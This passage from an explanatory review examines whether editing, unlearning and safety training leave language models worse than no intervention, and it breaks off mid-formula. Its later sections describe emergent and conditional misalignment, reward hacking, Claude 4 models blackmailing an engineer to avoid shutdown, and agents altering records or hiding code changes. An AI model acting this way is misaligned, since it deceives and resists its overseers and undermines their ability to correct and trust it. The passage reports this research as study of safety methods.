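After the DINM edit, the model's replies to harmless requests bore almost no resemblance to its original ones, and the fluency score suggests that they were highly repetitive. This is far worse than no edit for an assistant that mostly gets harmless requests, even though DINM's scores in the first column and the last two are close to ideal.

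On another model, two methods also made the target behaviour worse. The unedited Mistral 7B, in a later version than Wang and colleagues used, gave safe replies to 38.9% of harmful questions asked without a jailbreak. This fell to 12.2% after editing with FT-L and 22.9% with a method called WISE. Both methods had raised safe replies to the jailbreak prompts used for editing from 8.4% to more than 81%, so a test on those prompts alone would have shown only a large improvement.

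ToxEdit, the team's own method, avoids most of the damage by keeping the original weights alongside an edited copy. A classifier checks the model's activations and sends only requests that look harmful through the copy. When the team removed the classifier, similarity on harmless requests fell from 95.4 to 6.7. So the edit itself is about as destructive as DINM, and the model's usefulness depends on the classifier. The team trained and tested that classifier on prompts from the same benchmark. On Llama 2, ToxEdit also lowered the summarisation score from 22.3 to 19.4.

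Factual edits can unintentionally make a model more biased. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) compared five models before and after editing. The edited models showed, to varying degrees, more biased behaviour towards some demographic groups, and were less confident about the properties of Asian and African subjects. Changing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender was especially damaging to the models' knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work. A locality test that covers only other people would miss this damage.

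### Edits with little measured loss

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, a method for editing a model's knowledge, to two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo tested them on six tasks, including MMLU, grammar and sentiment. Unedited LLaDA averaged 76.3%, and every edited version in the main comparison stayed within 0.5 points of that. Unedited Dream averaged 70.5%, and its edited versions scored up to 1.8 points higher.

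The edits did succeed for one-token answers, 92% of the time in LLaDA and 97% in Dream. For four-token answers, success fell to 27% and 34%. Training the edit on partly filled blanks raised those rates to 73% and 80%, but the average still changed little.

The average hides some changes in individual scores. In one edited version of Dream, the logical inference score fell by 7 points while the grammar score rose by 7. With 500 edits and the correction, Dream averaged 68.0%, 2.5 points below the untouched model, but it averaged 70.8% with 2,000 edits. Park and Jo made each set of edits in a single batch, which avoids the repeated updates in Anand's experiment and probably explains some of the difference.

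Edited versions of LLaDA answered 17% to 19% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, about the same as the unedited model's 17.7%. Without that baseline, the low scores would look like severe damage from editing.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights alone and supply the new fact when someone asks about it. He et al. store new facts as text. For each question, a search program finds the most similar facts, and the model either picks the relevant one, which is added to the prompt, or reports that there is none. They compared this with ten editing methods, which made all their edits one after another. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B with 839 new facts, as percentages. "Follow-on questions" mostly depend on the new fact, such as a question about the currency of a person's new country.

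| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase | Locality | Follow-on questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 32.9 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 | 50.5 |
| New fact in the prompt | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 | 77.3 |

ROME erased nearly all the knowledge the test covered and added almost nothing. AlphaEdit had a higher average score than the unedited model, but it lost five sixths of the answers to unrelated questions, which few developers would accept. GRACE, which stores replacement activations for particular prompts, did well on the original wording of a question but poorly when it was reworded. On Llama 2, eight of the ten editing methods had a lower average score than the unedited model.

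The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editing methods. ROME and MEMIT were not designed for long sequences of single edits. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama 2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3. A fairer test would tune each method for each model and freeze the settings before the final evaluation. Supplying facts in the prompt also requires a search and an extra model call for every question. Even so, the gap on paraphrases and follow-on questions is large, and deleting a stored fact completely undoes the change. Combining the two approaches may be unwise, because Anand found that edited models were worse at judging the documents they received.

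Another option is to change activations instead of weights. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that replaces the activations for a person or thing whenever its name appears in the prompt. With 10,000 simultaneous edits to Llama 2 7B, edit success was 97.9%, compared with 38.1% for MEMIT and 12.1% for AlphaEdit. The model kept nearly all of its original ability in mathematics, inference and sentiment analysis, while thousands of edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit caused substantial losses in all three. But the edits also changed about a quarter of its answers to other questions about the same subjects.

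## When has unlearning left a model worse than no unlearning?

Unlearning, unlike model editing, doesn't specify a new answer that testers can check for, so most studies count a lower score on the forget set as progress. By that measure, unlearning almost always beats doing nothing, but a model that produced gibberish would also count as an improvement.

A better test compares the unlearned model with both the untouched model and a reference model retrained without the forget set. Unlearning can leave a model worse than no unlearning by removing abilities the untouched model had, or by making it less like the retrained model than the untouched model was.

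### Why a low forget score can be a failure

*Position*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that "machine unlearning" should mean only one thing, matching a model retrained without the data. Because training is partly random, retraining can produce many slightly different models. The paper therefore compares distributions of models, and one common version of its definition requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

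P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are close to zero, nobody can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

This definition limits how much a model may forget. Suppose retrained models can work out the answer to a question about the deleted data from other data, and so get it wrong only 10% of the time. If unlearned models get it wrong 50% of the time, then with δ = 0 the factor e^ε has to be at least 5, far above the value of 1 for an exact match. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) proves the general form of this limit. It also reports that, in simulated data, leaving one close relative of a deleted item in the training set cut the retrained model's typical error on that item to about an eighth.

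*Position* accepts that an unlearned model need not be compared with a retrained one when the aim is only to control what users see, but it calls this suppression and argues that researchers should test it as such. As a case where the comparison matters, it describes a company that trained a model on another firm's mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove them. A model that refused to answer those exact problems would pass the usual test but keep the mathematical ability it gained from the solutions.

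The bigger difficulty is that researchers often cannot build the reference. For knowledge from pretraining, they would have to find and remove every relevant document, then retrain the whole model. WMDP, the question set for hazardous knowledge, does not specify which training documents to remove, so it has no retrained reference. RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real people, has none either. TOFU, which uses invented authors, has one, but some later studies using TOFU left it out. Where full retraining is impossible, *Position* suggests repeating only the fine-tuning stage, running a smaller retraining study, or using the last copy of the model saved before it trained on the data.

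### An audit of 234 unlearned models

Khan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying knowledge they had added themselves. They took three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 multiple-choice questions to produce the original models. For the reference models, they repeated the fine-tuning without 100 of those questions, the forget set.

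Before unlearning anything, they checked that the test could work:

- The original model had to beat the reference by at least 15 points on the forget set. Otherwise there would have been little to forget.
- No forget question could have a copy in the retain set. MMBench, one of their two benchmarks, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would have left copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set.
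- The scoring had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the answer options missing from the prompt, one lenient rule gave a model 87% when checking for the right letter and 84% when checking for a wrong one.

They then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, with repeats for two of the three models, and measured each result's distance from the reference:

D = |F − F_ref| + |R − R_ref|

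On MMBench, the original LLaVA model scored 99% on the forget set and 95% on the retain set, while the reference scored 81% and 96%. The right amount of forgetting is therefore an 18-point drop in forget-set accuracy. Doing nothing leaves the model at a distance of 0.19 from the reference, the sum of the differences in accuracy on the two sets (0.18 + 0.01). At the highest learning rate, a method that trains the model on random wrong answers ruined accuracy on both sets, leaving a distance of 1.49. It also had the lowest forget-set accuracy of the six methods, so ranking them by forgetting alone would have put it first. The method closest to the reference at that learning rate just continued training on the retain set.

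Retain accuracy fell below 70% in 64 of the 234 models, a loss large enough to leave them farther from the reference scores than the untouched model, whatever happened on the forget set. Khan and colleagues call the other 170 models healthy, but 38 of them were no closer to the reference than the untouched model. In total, unlearning brought 102 of the 234 models (44%) no closer to the reference than doing nothing. Many of those 102 used learning rates that a careful developer would have rejected, so 44% is not the failure rate to expect in practice.

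The healthy models look much worse on measures other than accuracy.

| Measure on the forget set and, for test scores, the retain set | Closer to the reference than the untouched model | Not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores (D) | 132 | 38 |
| Predicted probabilities | 65 | 105 |
| Activations | 11 | 159 |

These results are compatible because D contains only two averages. If the reference gets 19 forget questions wrong, an unlearned model can match its score by getting a different 19 wrong. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers, which are much harder to match by accident. Suppose the original model is at distance d from the reference and unlearning moves it a distance s in an unrelated direction. With so many dimensions, that direction will be almost at right angles to the one leading to the reference, so the new distance is about

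√(d² + s²)

which is always more than d. A move of 0.6d, for instance, would leave the model 17% farther away. The median healthy model was in fact 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the model and benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if the methods lowered the score by some other route than undoing the original training.

The difference in activations seems to affect behaviour too, because the healthy models with lower forget scores also agreed less with the reference on questions that none of the models had trained on. The main weakness is that Khan and colleagues trained only one reference for each model and benchmark, with the same random seed as the original. Some of the extra distance may be the normal difference between two properly retrained models, which a second reference with another seed would have measured.

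They also checked whether forgotten answers were still in the model. In the main experiment, two of the three models had mostly memorised the questions in one fixed layout, so the team fine-tuned LLaVA again with the answer options in several different orders and made 36 more unlearned models. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the unlearned models missed some forget questions in the usual order but answered 25% of those correctly in every other order. The reference did so for 6%, but it had missed only 18 forget questions, so its 6% is a single question and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 26%. On MMBench the rates were 9% and 7%. These results are a reason to test with reordered options, but they are weak evidence of how much hidden knowledge remains.

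### Updates that changed almost nothing

Unlearning can also fail by barely changing the model, which can look like success if a table leaves out the untouched model. In an example from materials science, Polat and colleagues trained a regression model, not a language model, on 35,476 crystal structures to predict their formation energy. For 200 deletion requests, each for one structure, they compared six unlearning methods with exact retraining and with no update. The table shows medians. In the first column of figures, 1 means the same error on the deleted structure as after retraining. In the second, 1 means the same error on new structures as the untouched model.

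| Procedure | Error on the deleted structure | Error on new structures |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No update | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Further training on retained data | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Newton-style update | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB-style update | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.08 | 1.08 |

The Newton-style update has an error within 7% of the ideal and loses no accuracy, but doing nothing (second row) achieves practically the same. One structure among 35,476 has little influence on the model, so the untouched model was already close to the retrained one. Polat and colleagues show that for a broad class of stable models, the gap between the untouched and retrained models shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

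Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted record, was worse than no update on both measures. It left three times the error that retraining would, and made predictions for new structures 8.3% worse. The team used fixed settings for each method without tuning them, so gentler gradient ascent would probably have done less harm, though it might also have unlearned less.

### Hazardous knowledge and its harmless neighbours

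For hazardous knowledge, there is usually no model retrained without it, so the unlearned model has to be compared with the original. The side effects to look for are in subjects close to the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou, who classified unlearning by its effect on weights, also measured ordinary test accuracy on the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity, related harmless questions, and questions on other subjects. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. Guessing would score 25%.

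| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Harmless computer security | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 69.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 | 75.0 | 65.7 |
| Obliviate | 70.0 | 77.5 | 43.3 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 72.5 | 39.3 | 70.0 | 64.1 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 72.5 | 27.6 | 55.0 | 62.9 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 60.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 47.5 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 61.4 |
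| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 26.8 |

Four of the twelve methods tested, including gradient ascent, removed nearly everything else the model knew along with the hazardous knowledge. Three others, including Obliviate, barely changed the scores. Only the remaining five offered a real trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping the rest.

RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, has the best case of these methods. It removed most of the model's advantage over guessing on both hazardous topics and lowered its score on general subjects by one point. But scores also fell by 17.5 points on harmless biology questions and 25 points on harmless security questions, which a study testing only hazardous and general subjects would miss.

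The scores in those two columns are rough, however. They move in steps of 2.5 and 5 points, which suggests that they rest on about 40 and 20 questions. Ataee and Triantafillou also report a larger test, with 310 questions on college biology and virology and 100 on computer security. It has no row for the untouched model, so the comparison here is with three methods that barely changed the model. RMU got 61% of the biology and virology questions right, against 64% to 65% for those methods. On computer security it got 58%, against 79% to 82%. So the damage to harmless biology was probably about 4 points, not 17.5, while the damage to computer security was large.

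Results differ a great deal between models. On Qwen3 32B, ten of the twelve methods left the hazardous biology score at 82.8% to 83.1%, slightly above the untouched model's 81.5%. A small difference in how the team ran the untouched model is a more likely explanation than a real gain in dangerous knowledge. Ten different methods are unlikely to have taught the model the same small amount of dangerous biology, and their scores on other subjects rose by a similar amount. Either way, these methods did not work on that model at the settings used.

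Even successful unlearning may not last. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.9% on hazardous biology after unlearning with RMU, but a brief round of further training brought its score back to 69.4%, almost exactly where it had started. Its score on other subjects stayed about a point below the untouched model's. Someone who could retrain the model this way would therefore have regained the hazardous knowledge, with a model slightly worse at other subjects than if no unlearning had been done.

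But recovery tests need their own baseline, because the test may teach the model what it is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known about TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about the others. The model had presumably picked up patterns in how the questions were written. In another experiment, a specially optimised prompt raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had not undergone unlearning. To show that unlearned knowledge has come back, researchers should therefore run the same recovery test on a model that never had it. For WMDP, such a model rarely exists. Still, a return to within half a point of the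 original score, as with RMU, is hard to explain by patterns in the questions alone.

### Counting progress net of damage

With gains in one column and losses in another, it is tempting to combine them. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, do this with a score that gives the untouched model exactly zero. A second language model judges how well the answers match the correct ones. For the forget set, the researchers keep the best match that any of several rewordings or prompts with added examples can draw out. For the retain set, they average over rewordings. Calling these judge scores J, they compute

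gain = max(0, 1 − J_forget / J_forget,untouched)

damage = max(0, 1 − J_retain / J_retain,untouched)

net score = max(0, gain − damage)

The table shows some results of making Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion weights) forget ten public figures from RWKU. The fourth column gives the difference before the last formula replaces negative values with zero.

| Method | Gain (%) | Damage (%) | Gain − damage | Net score |
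|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 12.3 | 17.0 | −4.7 | 0 |
| NPO | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| JensUn | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

DPO did worse than no unlearning by this measure, but the net score does not show it because the researchers set negative values to zero. A method that destroyed the model would get the same score as one that did nothing. Setting negative values to zero makes sense for the gain, where it keeps random noise from counting as progress. In the net score, it hides when a method did more harm than good, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to unlearn.

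ATWU, the researchers' own method, did best. It learns which words in the forget set carry the information, such as names and occupations, and concentrates the forgetting on them instead of also suppressing ordinary words like "the". On TOFU, with Llama 3.1 8B, its gain was 95.2% and its damage 3.5%, and general knowledge stayed within 0.1 points of the untouched model's. These are single runs, but they are a strong example of unlearning beating no unlearning. On the smallest TOFU forget set, with a 1-billion-weight model, ATWU's gain was 41.7% and its damage 12.1%. Another method, WGA, had more damage (16.7%) than gain (11.1%) there.

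A net score also depends on which measures it leaves out. JensUn scored 88.3 on TOFU, second only to ATWU's 91.7. But the resulting model was far worse for everyday use than the untouched model. Its answers to general requests became highly repetitive, and it earned 11% of the points in head-to-head comparisons with the untouched model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Yüce and colleagues report these results beside the net score, and a developer should read them first.

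A more basic problem with the gain formula is that it gives full marks only when the model can answer nothing about the forget set. If the retrained reference could still answer some of the questions, a perfectly unlearned model would lose marks for matching it. Subtracting damage from gain also gives the two equal weight, so losing 1% of retained ability cancels out forgetting 1% of the forget set. That might suit a fictional-author benchmark, but a hospital and a social network would probably weigh the two differently.

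### When deletion exposes the deleted record

Removing a person's record from a model to protect their privacy can expose them more than leaving it in. In 2021, Min Chen and colleagues showed that someone who can query a model both before and after a deletion may be able to tell whose record was deleted. They adapted the usual test for such leaks, a membership inference attack, in which an attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Their version compared the outputs of both models, and it often worked better than an attack on the original model alone.

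This can happen even when the unlearning is perfect, because Chen and colleagues also tested full retraining. The algebra in Polat and colleagues' paper shows why in a simple case. For a regression with a fixed penalty on large weights, let w be the weights before deletion, w′ the weights after retraining, and a the deleted record's list of features. Then

M(w′ − w) = a × (the retrained model's error on the deleted record)

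where M is a matrix that depends on the features of all the training data. The change in the weights, multiplied by M, is a scaled copy of the deleted record. Martin Bertran and colleagues used this kind of relationship in 2024 to reconstruct deleted records from simple models almost perfectly. Large language models are much harder to analyse in this way, and a company that deletes many records at once makes it harder to isolate one. But anyone can keep an old copy of a model whose weights are public.

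An unlearned model's attack score is also hard to interpret on its own. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, the attack scored 0.19 on the retrained reference and 0.01 on the original model, meaning it distinguished the forget set from unseen questions better in the reference. The reference had never seen the forget set, so anyone who took a lower score to mean more forgetting would have wrongly ranked the original model above it.

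### Legal duties to delete

Sometimes a company cannot choose to do nothing. Feng and colleagues list laws that let people request deletion of their personal data, including Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, its British counterpart and California's privacy acts. Where such a law applies to a model, the company has to choose between unlearning, retraining and withdrawing the model. The untouched model is then useful only for measuring how much performance is lost by complying. That loss can still determine which option is best, since a method that ruins the model may be a worse choice than an expensive retraining run.

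None of the scores in this section can establish that a company has met its legal duty, as Khan and colleagues and Polat and colleagues each caution about their own methods. Even exact retraining may not give people what they want, because a retrained model can still repeat facts about someone if they appear in other documents that the company is legally allowed to keep. To prevent this, the company would also have to suppress those answers and then test the suppression for side effects.

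## When have safety training or safety instructions left a model worse?

Some models have behaved worse after safety training, or with a safety instruction, than they did without it, and their developers should have left them alone. There is stronger evidence that other interventions improve the model, but by less than the usual tests suggest. In those cases, the developer was right to intervene, but the test score is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

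### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The clearest examples of the second problem come from research on emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, and the model starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. It may give dangerous medical advice, lie about simple facts or praise Nazis. The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and another model grades the answers.

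Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies that other teams had proposed:

- Mix good examples in with the bad ones.
- Train the model on good examples after the bad ones.
- Use inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction in front of each bad example during training, telling the model that the bad behaviour is wanted. The developer then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Since the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, the model should have less reason to learn that it behaves badly in general.

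All three removed most or all of the misbehaviour on the standard questions. But some of it came back when the team changed the prompts to resemble the training data. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model's score on the TruthfulQA test. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a remark about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead.

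The effect was larger with insecure code. The team trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked the standard questions with and without a coding cue (an instruction to write the answer as Python text). The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs for each mix.

| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Coding cue, 20% insecure code | Coding cue, 90% insecure code |
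|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

On some questions, misbehaviour fell as the share of insecure code rose, so testing only one or two questions could easily mislead a developer.

To judge whether mixing helped, the right comparison is a model trained on the insecure code with no remedy. The original GPT-4o, which never saw that code, is better than either, but a developer who doesn't know which training examples are bad can't choose to leave them out. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier figures for GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone: 20% misaligned answers without a coding context and 65% with one. If a fraction p of prompts contains the cue, the overall rate is

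p × (rate with the cue) + (1 − p) × (rate without it)

If one prompt in 100 contained the cue, the model trained on 20% insecure code would misbehave at most 0.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for the model with no remedy. For a coding assistant with the cue in half its prompts, the rates would be about 11% and 43%. The earlier figures may come from slightly different tests, but the gap is large enough that mixing almost certainly helped. Dubiński and colleagues likewise say that the remedies often eliminate misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and also reduce it on prompts with a cue, so they may still be worth using if developers know their limits.

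Training on good examples afterwards left the least misaligned behaviour. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue and almost never without it. The original model's rate was zero. The team describes misbehaviour on two of the eight questions as substantial, but even if all the misaligned answers came from those two, their average rate would be under 2%.

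### Inoculation prompts

After inoculation prompting, stranger cues triggered misbehavior. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the model as a malicious assistant. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message), the trained models mostly behaved well. But they misbehaved when the system prompt told them to be truth-seeking or honest, which has no obvious link to insecure code. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not misbehave under those prompts, so the prompts alone were not the cause.

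In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format, which the team also used in its tests. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

| Model and test | Says its name is Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
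| No inoculation | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated, inoculation prompt restored | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The last row is the only clear case in these experiments of a remedy leaving a model worse than no remedy, and it happened only when the tester restored the inoculation prompt. That prompt is unlikely to appear in normal use. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, which is more worrying because a developer might well add it as a precaution. The results varied widely between training runs, and the team left out one of its ten runs because inoculation had failed there even without a system prompt. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

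Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts will cue misaligned answers. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models against five sets of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Some of the latter may simply be obedience to the prompt, which tells the model that it is evil.

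Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it answered each of many other prompts, and measured how similar they were to its average activations on the training examples. The more similar they were, the more misbehaviour the prompt tended to bring back (rank correlation 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in one with 14 billion weights). Similarity in meaning between the prompt and the inoculation prompt was a weaker predictor (0.67 and 0.51), though the comparison somewhat favours activations because the team chose the layer where they worked best. Still, a developer who looks for cues only among prompts that read like the training data will probably miss some.

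When the developer knows the cue, further training can remove most of the problem. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) took inoculated models, put the inoculation prompt back, and trained each model to answer as it did without the prompt. Misbehaviour with the prompt fell to nearly zero on average across three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. It also fell with paraphrased and indirect versions of the prompt. This method suits inoculation prompting, where the developer wrote the cue, but it helps less with unnoticed bad examples in a large training set.

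### Ordinary safety training after reward hacking

Most of these experiments used small, artificial training sets. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result in a more realistic setting. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. The team then gave these models ordinary safety training, using human preferences and chat-like prompts.

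According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the study, this training reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. It worked less well on agentic tests, where the model uses tools and acts on its own over several steps. On the worst of these, the misalignment rate was still 70% of what it had been before the training. Even there, safety training did better than none, but a developer who looked only at the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

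Inoculation prompting did better in the same study, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better there than in their own experiments partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had.

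Another possible reason is that Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% with ordinary training answers and 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning behind them. But much of that improvement may not have come from including the reasoning, because the rate was only 6.3% when the team generated the answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, the method Anthropic used, so they can't say how much conditional misalignment it leaves.

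### Teaching Claude to explain itself

Anthropic had already seen safety training fail to carry over from chat to tool use. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

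In one study, researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took a harmful action in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Unlike many of the studies covered so far, this one includes the model without extra training throughout the comparison.

| Extra training data | Millions of tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
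| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good actions | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | 30 | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning about values | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | 0–1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without any tools. This training data looks much less like the test than the other sets do, yet it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. The result depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

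Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice got the best overall result. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on the audit, even though it had brought the test score down to almost the same level as training on advice had. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

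They found the same pattern in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

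The researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without them. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These are strong results for safety training, though Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge their limits. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not think the methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that. A score of zero also applies only to the situations tested. Anthropic has since found other harmful behaviour in simulated deployments, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to some code.

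### When training on helpful data made a good model worse

In all the cases so far, safety training improved a model that had something wrong with it. A small replication in 2026 found what may happen when the model is fine to begin with. The researcher tried to reproduce conditional misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same kind of corrective data as Dubiński and colleagues: 10,000 conversations meant to show a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. As a control, the researcher also trained the original Qwen on this data without any bad data first.

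The test's 26 prompts were the eight standard questions and 18 that the researcher wrote, mostly about practical decisions such as whether to keep driving with grinding brakes. GPT-4o judged the answers. The "Seed" number identifies the training run, and the runs differed only in their random starting point.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Misaligned, with the Qwen name | Misaligned, without the Qwen name |
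|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Qwen | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, seed 0 | 50 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, seed 1 | 25 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, seed 2 | 25 | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The Qwen name is part of the model's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker and then describes it as a helpful assistant. In the last column, the researcher kept only the description. The researcher found the difference between the columns by accident. Qwen's software adds the default prompt whenever a developer doesn't supply one, so the prompt was in all 10,000 training examples and in the condition that the researcher first took for a neutral baseline. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to behave differently when the name was present, while the untouched model gave no misaligned answers either way.

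For seed 0, the percentages are based on 46 misaligned answers out of 1,084 with the name and 24 out of 1,257 without it, averaged so that each prompt counts equally. The untouched model had none out of 650 in either condition, so its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The denominators differ because the researcher dropped incoherent answers, and the fine-tuned model gave many more of those when the name was present. Counting all 1,300 answers in each condition gives 3.5% and 1.8%, so the filter accounts for only part of the gap between the two conditions.

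The rise over the untouched model appeared in all three training runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But it may depend heavily on the test. On the eight standard questions, including the name made almost no difference (0.04 percentage points), and three of the 26 prompts accounted for 47% of the gap. The researcher notes that nobody has independently validated the new prompts, that the effect is small and might not hold up under more thorough testing, and that a model with so much earlier training was not an ideal choice.

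The training data may not have been as harmless as its label suggests. GPT-4.1 had rewritten only the last answer in each conversation, and the others came from a dataset in which a previous audit found that about 6% of the preferred answers were harmful. Alternatively, any fine-tuning of this size might undo some of Qwen's original safety training. A matched training run on plainly harmless data could distinguish between the two explanations, but the project did not include one.

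In a preliminary test from the same project, using 20 of the prompts, the researcher also tried the data on a Qwen model already trained to give bad medical advice. Misalignment in that model fell from 59.6% to 8.3%, whereas in the healthy model the same data raised it from zero to 6.3%. The intervention was therefore much better than doing nothing for the first model and worse for the second. Both models ended up at a similar level, as one would expect if the data itself contained some bad behaviour.

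Gautam and colleagues found a clearer case of a method that backfired. They studied Gemma 3 27B, which produces text resembling emotional distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. They gave it tasks, rejected its answers for 20 turns, and had another model score each reply for frustration. In some runs, they also told Gemma in the system prompt that it could issue a command to delete itself.

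They tried to fix this with four versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to a clean one. In general form, it minimises

L = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

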